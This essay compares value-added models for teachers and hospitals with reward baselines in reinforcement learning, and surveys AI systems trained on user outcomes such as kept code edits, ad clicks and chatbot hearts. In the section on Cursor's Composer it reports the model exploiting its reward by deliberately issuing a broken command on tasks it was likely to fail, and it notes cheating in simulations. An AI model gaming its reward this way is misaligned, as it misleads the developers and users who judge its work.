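# Judging AI outputs by baseline-adjusted outcomes: lessons from value-added models

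## How a value-added model subtracts a baseline

A value-added model is a statistical model that estimates how much a provider, such as a teacher, school or hospital, contributes to the outcomes of the people it serves. It takes those outcomes, such as test scores, deaths or readmissions, and subtracts a baseline, which is the outcome expected for the same people from an average provider. Koedel, Mihaly and Rockoff (2015), in *Value-Added Modeling*, trace the name to the economics of production, where value added is the value a product gains at each stage of its making. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, date the pioneering studies of teachers to the 1970s and note that school districts from Washington D.C. to Los Angeles had begun to evaluate teachers this way. Health authorities publish similar figures for hospitals.

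Developers of AI systems now face much the same calculation. A company that runs a coding assistant can record whether users keep its edits, and an advertiser can record whether people click on an advert that a model wrote. Such deployment outcomes, recorded after an output reaches a real user, can serve as a reward signal, the number that a developer trains a model to increase. But whether a user keeps an edit also depends on the user and the task, so the developer needs a rough estimate of what would have happened anyway.

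### From scores to residuals

A teacher whose pupils start the year well ahead will see high scores at the end of it, however she teaches. A colleague with a weaker class may teach better and still have a lower average score. According to the National Academies' *Analytic Issues*, a chapter on the statistics of value-added, the aim is to know a counterfactual, which is how the same pupils would have scored under a different teacher. If schools assigned pupils to large classes at random, comparing the class averages would come close to showing this. Schools seldom do, and some deliberately match children to a teacher's style.

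Chetty and colleagues worked with the records of about 2.5 million children in one large American school district. They write a pupil's end-of-year score as a sum:

score = βX + μ + θ + ε

X stands for what the district already knew about the pupil, including last year's mathematics and English scores, age, sex, ethnicity, absences, suspensions and special education status, together with the class and school averages of these. The coefficients β give how many points each characteristic is worth. The teacher's value-added is μ, scaled so that the average teacher is at zero. The class shock θ shifts the whole class's scores for reasons unrelated to the teacher, such as a flu outbreak in the week of the test, and ε is noise specific to one pupil, such as a lucky guess.

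Chetty and colleagues first estimate β and subtract βX from each score, which leaves a residual containing the teacher effect, the class shock and the pupil noise. Averaging the residuals over a class cancels much of the pupil noise. They then predict a teacher's value-added in a given year from her class averages in other years. They leave out the year in question because otherwise a lucky class would raise both the estimate and the results used to check it. They give recent years more weight because teaching quality drifts, and they shrink noisy averages toward zero. In their data, a teacher one standard deviation better than average raises mathematics scores by about 0.14 of a standard deviation and English scores by about 0.1.

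Two invented classes of five pupils, with marks out of 100, show the central steps.

| Class | Last year's score | This year's score | Expected score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 67 | 68 | −1 |
| A | 75 | 68 | 72 | −4 |
| A | 80 | 71 | 76 | −5 |
| A | 85 | 76 | 80 | −4 |
| A | 90 | 83 | 84 | −1 |
| B | 40 | 46 | 44 | +2 |
| B | 45 | 53 | 48 | +5 |
| B | 50 | 53 | 52 | +1 |
| B | 55 | 61 | 56 | +5 |
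| B | 60 | 62 | 60 | +2 |

Within each class, a pupil who scored 10 points higher last year scores about 8 points higher this year, so the coefficient on last year's score is 0.8. A constant of 12 makes the two teachers' effects average zero, so the expected score is 12 + 0.8 × last year's score. Class A averages 73 against an expected 76, and class B averages 55 against an expected 52. The average residuals are therefore −3 for A and +3 for B, so B's teacher has the higher value-added even though B's raw average is 18 points lower.

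The estimated gap between the teachers depends heavily on that coefficient. Fitting one line through all ten pupils, ignoring who taught them, would give a slope of about 0.64, because the better teacher has the weaker class and the slope absorbs part of her effect. The gap would then shrink from 6 points to about 1. Chetty and colleagues avoid this by fitting β only on differences between pupils of the same teacher. A cruder method, which Koedel and colleagues call a gain-score model, fixes the coefficient at 1 and takes each pupil's gain over last year. Here it would double the gap to 12 points, since A's pupils fell by 7 points on average and B's rose by 5. Koedel and colleagues report that the fitted coefficient on last year's score usually lies between 0.6 and 0.8 before any correction for errors in the tests, so a gain-score model tends to predict scores that are too high for pupils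 who started high.

One year of data also cannot separate the teacher's effect from the class shock. If a burst pipe closed class A's room for two weeks, the class's −3 may have nothing to do with teaching.

The choice of X also matters, because a baseline can remove too little or too much. The National Academies chapter gives a hypothetical example in which well-off parents pay for private coaching before an important fourth-grade test. Their children score higher than predicted, and the school gets credit for the tutors' work. In fifth grade the coaching stops, the children score lower than their inflated fourth-grade scores predicted, and the school's measured value-added drops. In practice, most of the adjustment comes from last year's scores. Chetty and colleagues estimate that more than 40 percent of a predicted difference between teachers does not appear if the model omits those scores,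 compared with about 5 percent if it controls only for the pupil's own earlier scores.

### Observed and expected deaths

In health care, the same subtraction is called risk adjustment, and the baseline comes from patients' age, diagnoses and medical history. In *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?*, Chandra, Dalton and Staiger (2023) write a patient's outcome as a hospital effect, plus coefficients times risk factors, plus an error. This equation has the same form as the one for teachers, and the next steps also match. They take the residuals, average them by hospital and year, and predict each year's average from the other years. Using more than 30 million Medicare admissions, they found that unadjusted figures overstate by 40 percent the differences in mortality that hospitals cause, while adjusted figures overstate them by about 7 percent or less.

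New York has published adjusted death rates for heart surgery for decades. In the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018), the department's analysts estimate each patient's chance of dying from the risk factors that hospitals report. The average of those chances over a hospital's patients is its expected death rate, the rate it would have had if it performed exactly like the state as a whole. The department then divides the observed rate by the expected one and multiplies by the statewide rate, which for bypass operations in 2015 was 1.56 percent. Four of the 38 hospitals, with the plain difference added, looked like this:

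| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Observed (%) | Expected (%) | Observed minus expected | Risk-adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westchester | 149 | 4 | 2.68 | 2.15 | 0.53 | 1.94 |
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 3.14 | 2.28 | 0.86 | 2.14 |
| Good Samaritan, Suffern | 108 | 2 | 1.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 2.63 |

A larger share of patients died at Westchester than at Buffalo General, but Westchester has the lower adjusted rate because its patients were much sicker to begin with. Maimonides and Good Samaritan also switch order after adjustment, but only because New York divides the actual death rate by the expected rate, whereas the teacher model subtracts the expected result from the actual one. If New York subtracted, Maimonides would still rank as the worse of the two. Dividing gives an extra death more weight at a hospital where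 few deaths were expected, while subtracting gives every extra death per hundred patients the same weight. Neither method is wrong, but a table of rankings doesn't show that someone chose between them.

Chance matters more than either. All four hospitals are statistically indistinguishable from the state average, and Good Samaritan's figure is based on only two deaths. With one fewer death, its adjusted rate would have been about 1.3 percent.

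England's health service publishes a similar ratio for deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge. The *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 hospital trusts and 282,000 deaths in the year to March 2026. Ninety-nine trusts fell within the expected range, 11 above it and 8 below. The health service warns that the ratio is not a measure of quality of care, and that a high figure is a "smoke alarm" calling for investigation. New York's health department, however, uses its adjusted rate as a measure of quality, though it lists ways the figure can mislead, including chance and differences in how hospitals code risk factors. The two bodies use nearly identical arithmetic but disagree about how safely one can attribute what remains after the subtraction to the provider.

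### The baseline in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Given a context x (for a language model, the prompt and whatever precedes it), the model has a probability π(y|x) of producing each possible output y. It produces one, a person or a program assigns that output a reward R, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes REINFORCE, a method Ronald Williams published in 1992, as supervised learning in which the model's own actions are the labels, weighted by how good they turned out to be.

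Each sampled output y contributes R × ∇log π(y|x) to the update. The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the reward R determines how far to move. The average of this product over many samples is the policy gradient.

Trouble starts when all rewards are positive. Every output that the model happens to produce then gets a push upward, including the bad ones, and the better outputs win only because their pushes are slightly larger. Many samples go into finding that small difference. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), which may depend on the context but not on the output, and to use R − b(x) instead of R. Researchers call this difference the advantage. Two lines of algebra justify it, the second written for a single parameter:

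E[b(x) ∇log π(y|x)] = b(x) Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = b(x) ∇Σ π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

Var[(R − b) ∇log π] = E[(R − b)² (∇log π)²] − (E[R ∇log π])²

The first line uses the identity π∇log π = ∇π. The probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the baseline drops out of the average. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) gives this argument for a theorem that Richard Sutton and colleagues presented in 2000. In the second line, the last term is the same for every baseline, so the baseline affects the variance only through the (R − b)² term, which is small when b is close to the usual rewards for this context. According to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a baseline equal to the expected reward gives nearly the lowest possible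 variance.

Suppose a model with one adjustable parameter has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and the rewards are 11 for the good one and 10 for the bad one. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the good output and −0.5 for the bad. Without a baseline, a sample contributes either +5.5 or −5 to the gradient estimate. These contributions average 0.25 but vary widely. With a baseline of 10.5, both outputs contribute exactly +0.25, so a single sample gives the exact average. A baseline of 50, far from either reward, gives −19.5 and +20, which still average 0.25 but are much noisier.

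### Cutting noise and removing bias

A bad baseline has worse consequences. If we replace the expected score for each pupil in the two classes with a single number, 64, the average of all ten scores, class A gets +9 and class B gets −9. This ranks the teachers in the wrong order, and adding more pupils of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting the ranking.

Policy-gradient training and value-added models both subtract an expected outcome. In training, the subtraction only makes the estimate less noisy, but in judging providers it has to make the comparison fair. A policy gradient compares outputs that one model might give in the same context, and the model samples them at random with probabilities that depend only on that context. Difficult cases are therefore spread fairly across good and bad outputs, as in a randomised experiment. Teachers and hospitals don't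 get their cases at random, so a value-added baseline has to adjust for differences in those cases by calculation. Any difference between pupils that X misses can end up in a teacher's score.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states that a baseline keeps the training gradient unbiased if, given what came before, any extra information it uses is independent of the piece of output being evaluated. The baseline can therefore use a reference answer written in advance, but not the output's own reward or any feedback the output later provokes. For a deployed assistant, this would allow a baseline that uses the user's past behaviour but rule out one that uses the user's next message, which the output may have shaped. Value-added models need a similar precaution. Last year's score is a sensible control because the current teacher did not influence it, but homework marks from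 the current year would be a poor one because the teacher may have affected them.

### Several outputs to one prompt, or only one

When the task is a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a developer can put the same question to the model several times and use the group's average score as the baseline for each answer. This group-relative baseline is best known from an algorithm called GRPO. No school could have such a baseline, because a pupil can't go through the same year under several different teachers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example in which four attempts at one question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. The difficulty of the question cancels out because it is the same for all four attempts.

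Strictly, the group mean breaks the independence rule because it includes each answer's own reward. A leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other answers' rewards, satisfies the rule and gives advantages of +2/3 and −2/3 in the example. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the advantages from the two baselines always differ by a constant factor, here three quarters, so using the group mean changes only the size of the step.

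The usual form of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and *Beyond Binary* (2026) notes that this introduces a bias related to difficulty. When half the attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every advantage. When one attempt in eight succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples every advantage. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

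A product in daily use offers no such groups. A user who asks for an edit usually sees one and keeps or discards it, so nobody learns what that person would have done with seven other edits. Hu, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) note in *FlashREINFORCE* that group methods are hard to apply to online interactions that produce a single attempt. The team instead subtracts the average reward of a whole batch of different prompts. In a controlled comparison on 1,460 mathematics problems, one training run used one answer to each of 128 prompts per update, and the other used four answers to each of 32 prompts. The two runs stayed within half a point of each other in accuracy. The guarantee proved above holds only on average, though, and a training run can still go wrong. When Hu and colleagues gave every token equal weight, long failures outweighed short successes, and responses grew until 45.3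 percent of them hit the length limit. Averaging within each response before averaging across responses prevented this.

A batch average ignores differences between cases. That may be tolerable where a program can check the answers, but deployment outcomes also vary with the user's mood, skill and patience, and a baseline that ignores these leaves a lot of noise in the signal. Predicting the reward for each case is more promising. Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI, train a value function, a second model that predicts the reward from the context. They fit it by minimising squared error, much as a value-added study fits test scores to earlier scores. The method needs only one output per prompt, and a poor prediction makes the gradient noisier without biasing it. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles with one attempt per prompt, the ordinary value function stopped helping sooner than one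 that was also given the correct answer. A deployed assistant has no answer key, but the finding suggests that the predictor would benefit from whatever else the developer knows about a case beforehand.

Other single-output methods build the forecast differently. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the group with a running estimate of the model's success rate on each prompt, and discounts old results faster the more the model has changed since. Chetty and colleagues give distant school years less weight for a similar reason. But this estimate requires repeated prompts, and real users rarely type the same prompt twice. *Single-rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned value model, as Venkatraman and colleagues do, and updates it more often than the model being trained. Its test of learning from a changing environment uses a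 simulation rather than a live product.

A developer with a working forecast might also want to use it to rank two versions of an assistant by how far each beats its forecasts. Suppose the forecast ignores who the user is. Experts keep 50 percent of the edits from either version and beginners keep 80 percent, so the versions are equally good. If four in five of version 1's users are experts and four in five of version 2's are beginners, users will keep 56 percent of version 1's edits and 74 percent of version 2's. When the developer trains either version by itself, the missing information only adds some noise. In the ranking, it gives version 2 an 18-point lead that comes entirely from the different mix of users.

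## AI systems already trained on deployment outcomes

To find out which of two versions of a model is better, a company usually runs an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random. Each version then gets the same mix of experts and beginners on average, so nobody has to forecast what each user would have done. The outcomes that companies train on rarely come from random assignment, because they are collected during ordinary use, and developers have found quite different substitutes for randomization.

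### Two texts for one advert

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations on their ad text, and they choose up to five versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model for this tool, on click-through rates, the share of views that lead to a click. Purchases would be closer to what advertisers want, but they are too rare to give a usable signal.

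Wording is only one influence on clicks. The image, the audience and the line of business matter too, and estate agents can expect very different rates from restaurants. The team therefore used adverts for which people had written several texts and left everything else unchanged. Each training pair consists of two texts for the same advert, so the advertiser, image, title and targeting are identical, and the text with the higher click-through rate wins. From about 7 million such pairs the team fitted a reward model, a second model that gives a score r(x, y) to text y for advert x:

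P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so anything that raises both equally, such as a restaurant's popularity, cancels out. Suppose a restaurant's two texts get click rates of 4.0 and 3.6 percent, and an estate agent's get 1.2 and 1.0 percent. A model trained to predict raw rates would mostly learn that restaurants attract clicks, while the differences within each pair reflect only the wording. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on raw rates and found it worse at ranking similar texts.

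The two texts in a pair may have reached different kinds of viewers. Meta's delivery tool tests the texts and favors whichever engages people most, and the team does not report assigning viewers to texts at random. Chance also decides the winner in many pairs. The team required at least 2,000 views per text, and 2,000 views at a 3 percent click rate produce about 60 clicks, give or take 8. The finished reward model picked the winner in about 57 percent of new pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

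Meta then trained the language model to raise this score, with penalties for long texts and for drifting far from the original model. It did this in one round, using old adverts written by people, so AdLlama never learned from clicks on its own texts.

Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good adverts. Over 10 weeks in early 2024, after adjusting for each advertiser's history, click-through rates were 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3 percent of views instead of 3.1. Given the standard error, the plausible range is about 0.7 to 13 percent. An advertiser whose past click-through rate was twice another's could expect a current rate only about 1.5 times as high, so past results carry over in part, much as pupils' scores do. Without adjustment, the two groups had rates of 3.04 and 3.44 percent, a gap of 13 percent.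 Random assignment makes both comparisons fair, but the difference between their results shows how imprecise the estimate is, even with this many advertisers.

The test also didn't isolate the effect of wording. Advertisers could edit or ignore the suggestions, and those with AdLlama ran more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8 for those without it. Some of the extra clicks may have come from giving the delivery tool more texts to choose from.

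### Hearts and complaints from chatbot users

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues turned these hearts into a reward signal. They chose hearts partly because new users who give more of them are more likely to be active in their second week.

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team assembled a million replies, selected so that 10 percent had hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one, given up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. The training used no matched pairs. The model's input also didn't include how often each user gives hearts in general, so the model could score a style of reply too highly because the users who tend to receive it give hearts often.

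At the next stage, Meta compares replies to the same prompt. The chat model writes four replies, the reward model scores them, and training favours the highest-scoring. Much of the difference between users cancels out in this comparison, but it relies on predicted Love reactions instead of actual ones. The predictions had some support, since the average predicted score across ten earlier chat models had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in Love reactions in live tests.

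Han and colleagues trained three versions, giving love reactions (hearts) a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts in each group. Hearts per million prompts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 (9.7 percent) with the smaller weight and to 1,280 (28 percent) with the larger.

The larger gain in hearts is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller one is less certain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though Meta randomised users, who may each send many prompts. Allowing for this would probably widen the interval. Meta's helpfulness scores, which come from a model trained on expert ratings, fell by 4 percent and 16 percent, and the version with the larger weight started saying goodbye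 unnecessarily.

Users complain about answers far more often than they praise them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million ChatGPT conversations and found that in 26.5 percent of user messages, the user tried again and gave some feedback on the last answer, while 1.25 percent of messages were praise. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), has two forms. In one, a model rewrites its answer to address the complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the original. In the other, the model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them against that user's known preferences, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

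The rewriting method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent, with complaints supplied by simulated users. For ordinary conversations, the team used stored logs and replaced ChatGPT's answers with text from Llama, an open Meta model, so the complaints were about a different model's answers. A human study supported the gains, but the team did not test the method in a live product.

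### Code that users keep

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on its users' behaviour several times a day. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

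0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. Cursor subtracts the 0.25 only when the model shows something, so the subtraction penalizes interrupting the user and changes what the model learns to do, unlike the policy-gradient baseline it resembles.

Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-suggestion model and collect data for the next update. The version it released in September 2025 made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 old suggestions, removing 21 of the rejected ones would leave 30 accepted out of 79, a rate 27 percent higher, with no suggestion improved. The published figures are therefore consistent with a model that mainly learned when to show nothing. That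 was Cursor's stated aim, but the figures are weak evidence that the model writes better code.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that aiming for the highest acceptance rate could also favour many short, simple suggestions. For its Copilot assistant, GitHub moved to a mix of measures that includes how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Cursor uses a similar outcome for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks and edits files itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, collects billions of tokens of interaction and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs standard tests on it and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit. Part of the reward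 comes from the edits, but Cursor has not published the formula or said what baseline, if any, it subtracts. Its engineers call the signal noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

They argue for training on real users because developers can simulate a computer much more easily than the person directing it. A simulated user introduces errors, and the model may adapt to them. Training on live use avoids this problem, but it also gave Composer loopholes to exploit, such as deliberately issuing a broken command on a task it was likely to fail. Simulation remains the main method. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for a later model, Composer 2.5, as for Composer 2.

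In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 percent more often and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no sample size, duration or margin of error, so readers can't tell how far these changes exceed chance. Delays also fell by 10.3 percent. Faster answers might please users even if the code were no better, and the published results don't separate the effects of speed and code quality.

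### Customer service and personal agents

The software company Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin and charges 99 cents for each conversation it resolves. According to VentureBeat, Intercom trained its own model, Apex, with reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. Some of those outcomes are ambiguous, because a customer who gave up can look the same as one who got an answer. *Was that helpful?* (Ribeiro, 2025) explains that Intercom assumes a resolution when a customer leaves without giving feedback or reaching a human agent. The company counts confirmed resolutions separately.

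Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) describes a large gaming customer whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 percent when Apex took over. The mix of people contacting support seldom changes much overnight, so the rise is some evidence that Apex performed better. But Intercom chose the example, and one company's result may not be typical. Fin advertises that the newer Apex 2.0 achieves 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than its predecessor, but doesn't describe the test.

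Personal agents, which carry out tasks for one person, offer even fewer cases to compare. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains the agent while its owner uses it, using whatever follows each action, including repeated requests and corrections. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a judge model converts this evidence into a numerical reward, while a separate procedure teaches the agent from any corrections in it. A reply of "no, the other file" thus lowers the reward and also points to the right action. However, the reward depends on how the judge interprets the reply, and a curt user may sound dissatisfied with good work.

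Some platforms can build random assignment into the learning process. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an AI agent proposes changes to a recommendation system over successive rounds. Each round runs on 10 percent of live traffic against a control group of the same size. The control group's result serves as the baseline, so no prediction is needed. However, each comparison takes up a fifth of the traffic and evaluates a whole strategy rather than each recommendation.

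### Forecasts and the events that settle them

A forecast is easier to judge than an advert or an edit because forecasting an event seldom changes it. Any number of forecasts can therefore be scored against the same outcome, so the group baseline can be used again. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model makes four forecasts of each event. Once the outcome is known, each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome, minus the average of the four logarithms.

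Suppose the four forecasts are 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and the true chance is 70 percent.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.21 | +0.59 | +0.03 |
| 70% | −0.06 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 80% | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| 90% | +0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

When events have a 70 percent chance of happening, the honest forecast of 70 percent scores best over many of them. On any single event, the most extreme forecast on the correct side scores best, because subtracting the group average adjusts for the question's difficulty but not for luck in the result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) identifies this variance as a weakness of rewards based only on outcomes. Such rewards also do little to show which research steps helped, and they may encourage a model to simply state how often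 similar events happen.

Developers can train quickly on events that are already over, but an agent that searches the web may find the answer. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that the best policy under its training reward is also the best forecaster if no such information leaks in. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) uses more than 2,100 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and filters out pages published after each question's cutoff date. Its reward is based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result. Training improved calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, by 30 to 40 percent. On 265 test questions, the small trained model scored 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model that Anthropic has since superseded, at about 5 percent of the cost. The difference is too small to rank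 them, but matching the larger model at that cost is a substantial result.

*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the leak by waiting for the results. Its agent makes forecasts at 8 p.m., and the next evening the system looks up the results, assigns rewards and updates the model. It discards questions that still have no answer. This favours events that sources report promptly, but the agent cannot use it to avoid a bad score because it does not control when sources publish.

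When questions take months to settle, waiting for their outcomes is impractical. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains an agent on 680 questions that were still open during training, so the agent could not look up the answers, but the outcomes were not available as rewards either. Instead, a judge model rates each stretch of the agent's work against a rubric, so the system is not trained on outcomes.

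### The systems side by side

In the table, "baseline" means whatever the training process compares an output or strategy with. The last column marks cases where a company randomised users only to test the finished model.

| System | Provider judged | Outcome | Delay | Baseline in training | Anything randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Model writing adverts | Click-through rate | Time to gather at least 2,000 views | Another text for the same advert | Advertisers, in the final test |
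| Meta's chatbot | Chat model | Love reaction | Usually within the conversation | Other replies to the same prompt, by predicted hearts | Users, in the final test |
| RLHI | Chat model | User's follow-up message | One turn | Original answer, or the lowest-scoring of 64 | No live test |
| Cursor Tab | Autocomplete model | Suggestion accepted or rejected | Moments | Fixed 25% threshold in the simple version | The model's own sampling |
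| Composer | Coding agent | Edit kept, dissatisfied follow-up | Usually under an hour | Not published | Assignment to versions, in A/B tests |
| Fin Apex | Customer-service model | Conversation resolved | End of the conversation | Not published | Not stated |
| A/B Agent | Recommendation strategy | Result of a live test | One test round | Control group of equal size | Traffic, in every round |
| *Future-as-Label* | Forecasting model | Whether an event happens | Until the event is settled | Average of four forecasts of the same event | The model's own sampling |

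## Three views on what adjusted outcomes are good for

Cursor uses its users' responses to update Composer several times a day, while England's health service treats a high adjusted death ratio only as a reason to investigate. Researchers who study teachers have argued for decades about which approach is right. Some think adjusted outcomes are good enough to act on. Others would use them to compare groups but not to decide an individual's future. More sceptical researchers think adjusted outcomes stay informative only while nobody's pay or job depends on them.

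### Better than the alternatives

In Education Next's *Presumed Averageness*, the economist Thomas Kane imagines an ambulance driver asking a heart-attack patient to choose between two hospitals. At one, 75 percent of such patients die, and at the other 20 percent do, but neither rate is statistically significantly different from the average. Kane expects no patient to be indifferent. Researchers using a significance test assume there is no difference, and reject that assumption only when chance would rarely produce so large a gap. That is sensible for a new vaccine, but Herbert Simon argued in 1945 that some choices call for another rule. If someone must choose now, and a mistake in either direction would be about equally bad, the best rule is to take the option with the better odds, whether or not the difference is significant.

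Kane applies this to tenure, the decision to give a teacher a permanent post. A school could presume that each teacher is average until proved worse, or it could compare the teacher with the novice it would otherwise hire. Kane and Douglas Staiger tried both rules on teachers in three large urban districts who had at least six years of value-added scores. Based on a single year's score, the first rule would deny tenure to fewer than 1 percent of teachers, and the second would deny it to 25 percent. Of the teachers on whom the rules disagreed, 86 percent had below-average value-added over their careers. Presuming that all of these teachers are average protects the other 14 percent but harms the children taught by the 86 percent.

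The 86 percent figure somewhat overstates Kane's case. His rule compares a teacher with the average novice, who is slightly worse than the average teacher, so some of those 86 percent would still have been better than their replacements. Many people would also reject the premise that the two mistakes are equally bad, because a teacher who unfairly loses her job is harmed in a way that pupils' scores don't measure.

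A developer choosing between two versions of a model is closer to Simon's case, since neither version has a livelihood to lose. If one version does slightly better in an A/B test and the two are equally safe and cheap, releasing that version is the better bet even if the difference is not statistically significant. An ordinary policy-gradient update in reinforcement learning goes further and uses every advantage estimate without testing whether it differs significantly from zero.

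The case for acting on adjusted outcomes also depends on the stakes. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2021), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers*, estimate that if a school uses three years of data to identify a teacher in the bottom 5 percent, replacing her with an average one raises a class's future earnings by $270,000 in present value. They still call value-added only "one useful input" for finding great teachers.

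Defenders of value-added also ask what schools would use in its place. The American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2015) publicly warned of the technical limits of these models. Brookings' *Response to AERA statement on value-added measures* objects that the association called classroom observation a promising alternative without citing evidence for it. According to the response, observers often fail to distinguish between teachers at all, and their ratings predict pupils' test results less well than value-added does. The response also says that value-added is about as reliable as performance measures in other jobs of similar complexity, and that rejecting every measure that makes errors would leave evaluators with none.

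Cursor's engineers make a similar comparison when they prefer real users to error-prone simulated ones. Jackson and colleagues add that live use makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Programmers with work to finish are less forgiving, so each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. The argument holds for faults that users soon notice, such as an edit that doesn't run, but a security hole in working code may go unnoticed for months.

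### Sound for groups, unsafe for individuals

Opponents of value-added models often cite the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014). The association wrote that it was neither promoting nor condemning specific uses, and the Shanker Institute's *A Quick Look At The ASA Statement On Value-Added* disputes the claim that it wanted to keep the models out of accountability altogether. Still, its cautions apply most strongly to judgments about individuals. The association warned that value-added scores typically measure correlation, so an effect credited to a teacher may have another cause. The scores also have large standard errors, even with several years of data, which makes rankings unstable. More years of data reduce the error due to chance, but a model that underrates people who teach a certain kind of pupil will do so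 every year.

The association was more comfortable with comparing the average scores of teachers from different training programmes. If luck typically moves one teacher's score by 3 points, it moves the average of 100 teachers by only about 0.3, provided their luck is independent. An AI model version that serves a million users is more like a training programme than a single teacher, so noise is a weaker objection to ranking versions than to ranking teachers. But averaging does not correct for differences in the kinds of users each version attracts.

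The statement's most quoted figure is that teachers account for about 1 to 14 percent of the variability in test scores. The association rejected the interpretation that teachers hardly matter. An effect can be worth acting on even if it accounts for a small share of the variance. Variance is measured in squared units, so the teacher effect that Chetty and colleagues found in mathematics, 0.14 of a standard deviation, accounts for 0.14², or about 2 percent, of the variance in scores.

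In *Problems with the use of student test scores to evaluate teachers*, a 2010 report from the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, Baker, Barton and colleagues argue more directly against letting scores decide. They accept that value-added is fairer than comparing raw scores, but object to giving it so much weight. Some states were planning to base half of a teacher's evaluation on tests of basic skills, although pupils' gains also depend on tutors, other teachers and what happens over the summer. There was also no strong evidence that the teachers schools dismissed would be the weakest, or that their replacements would be better. Baker and colleagues would build evaluation on the judgment of supervisors and peers, with test scores playing a modest part. They add that private firms seldom judge professional staff by narrow numerical measures.

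Kane cites this report by Baker and colleagues as an example of misused significance testing. His criticism is only partly fair, because they want schools to gather other evidence about a teacher, not to presume that she is average. Staiger and five other scholars defended value-added in a report that The Hechinger Report's *New Brookings report from scholars in favor of value-added measures* describes as in some ways a direct reply to Baker and colleagues.

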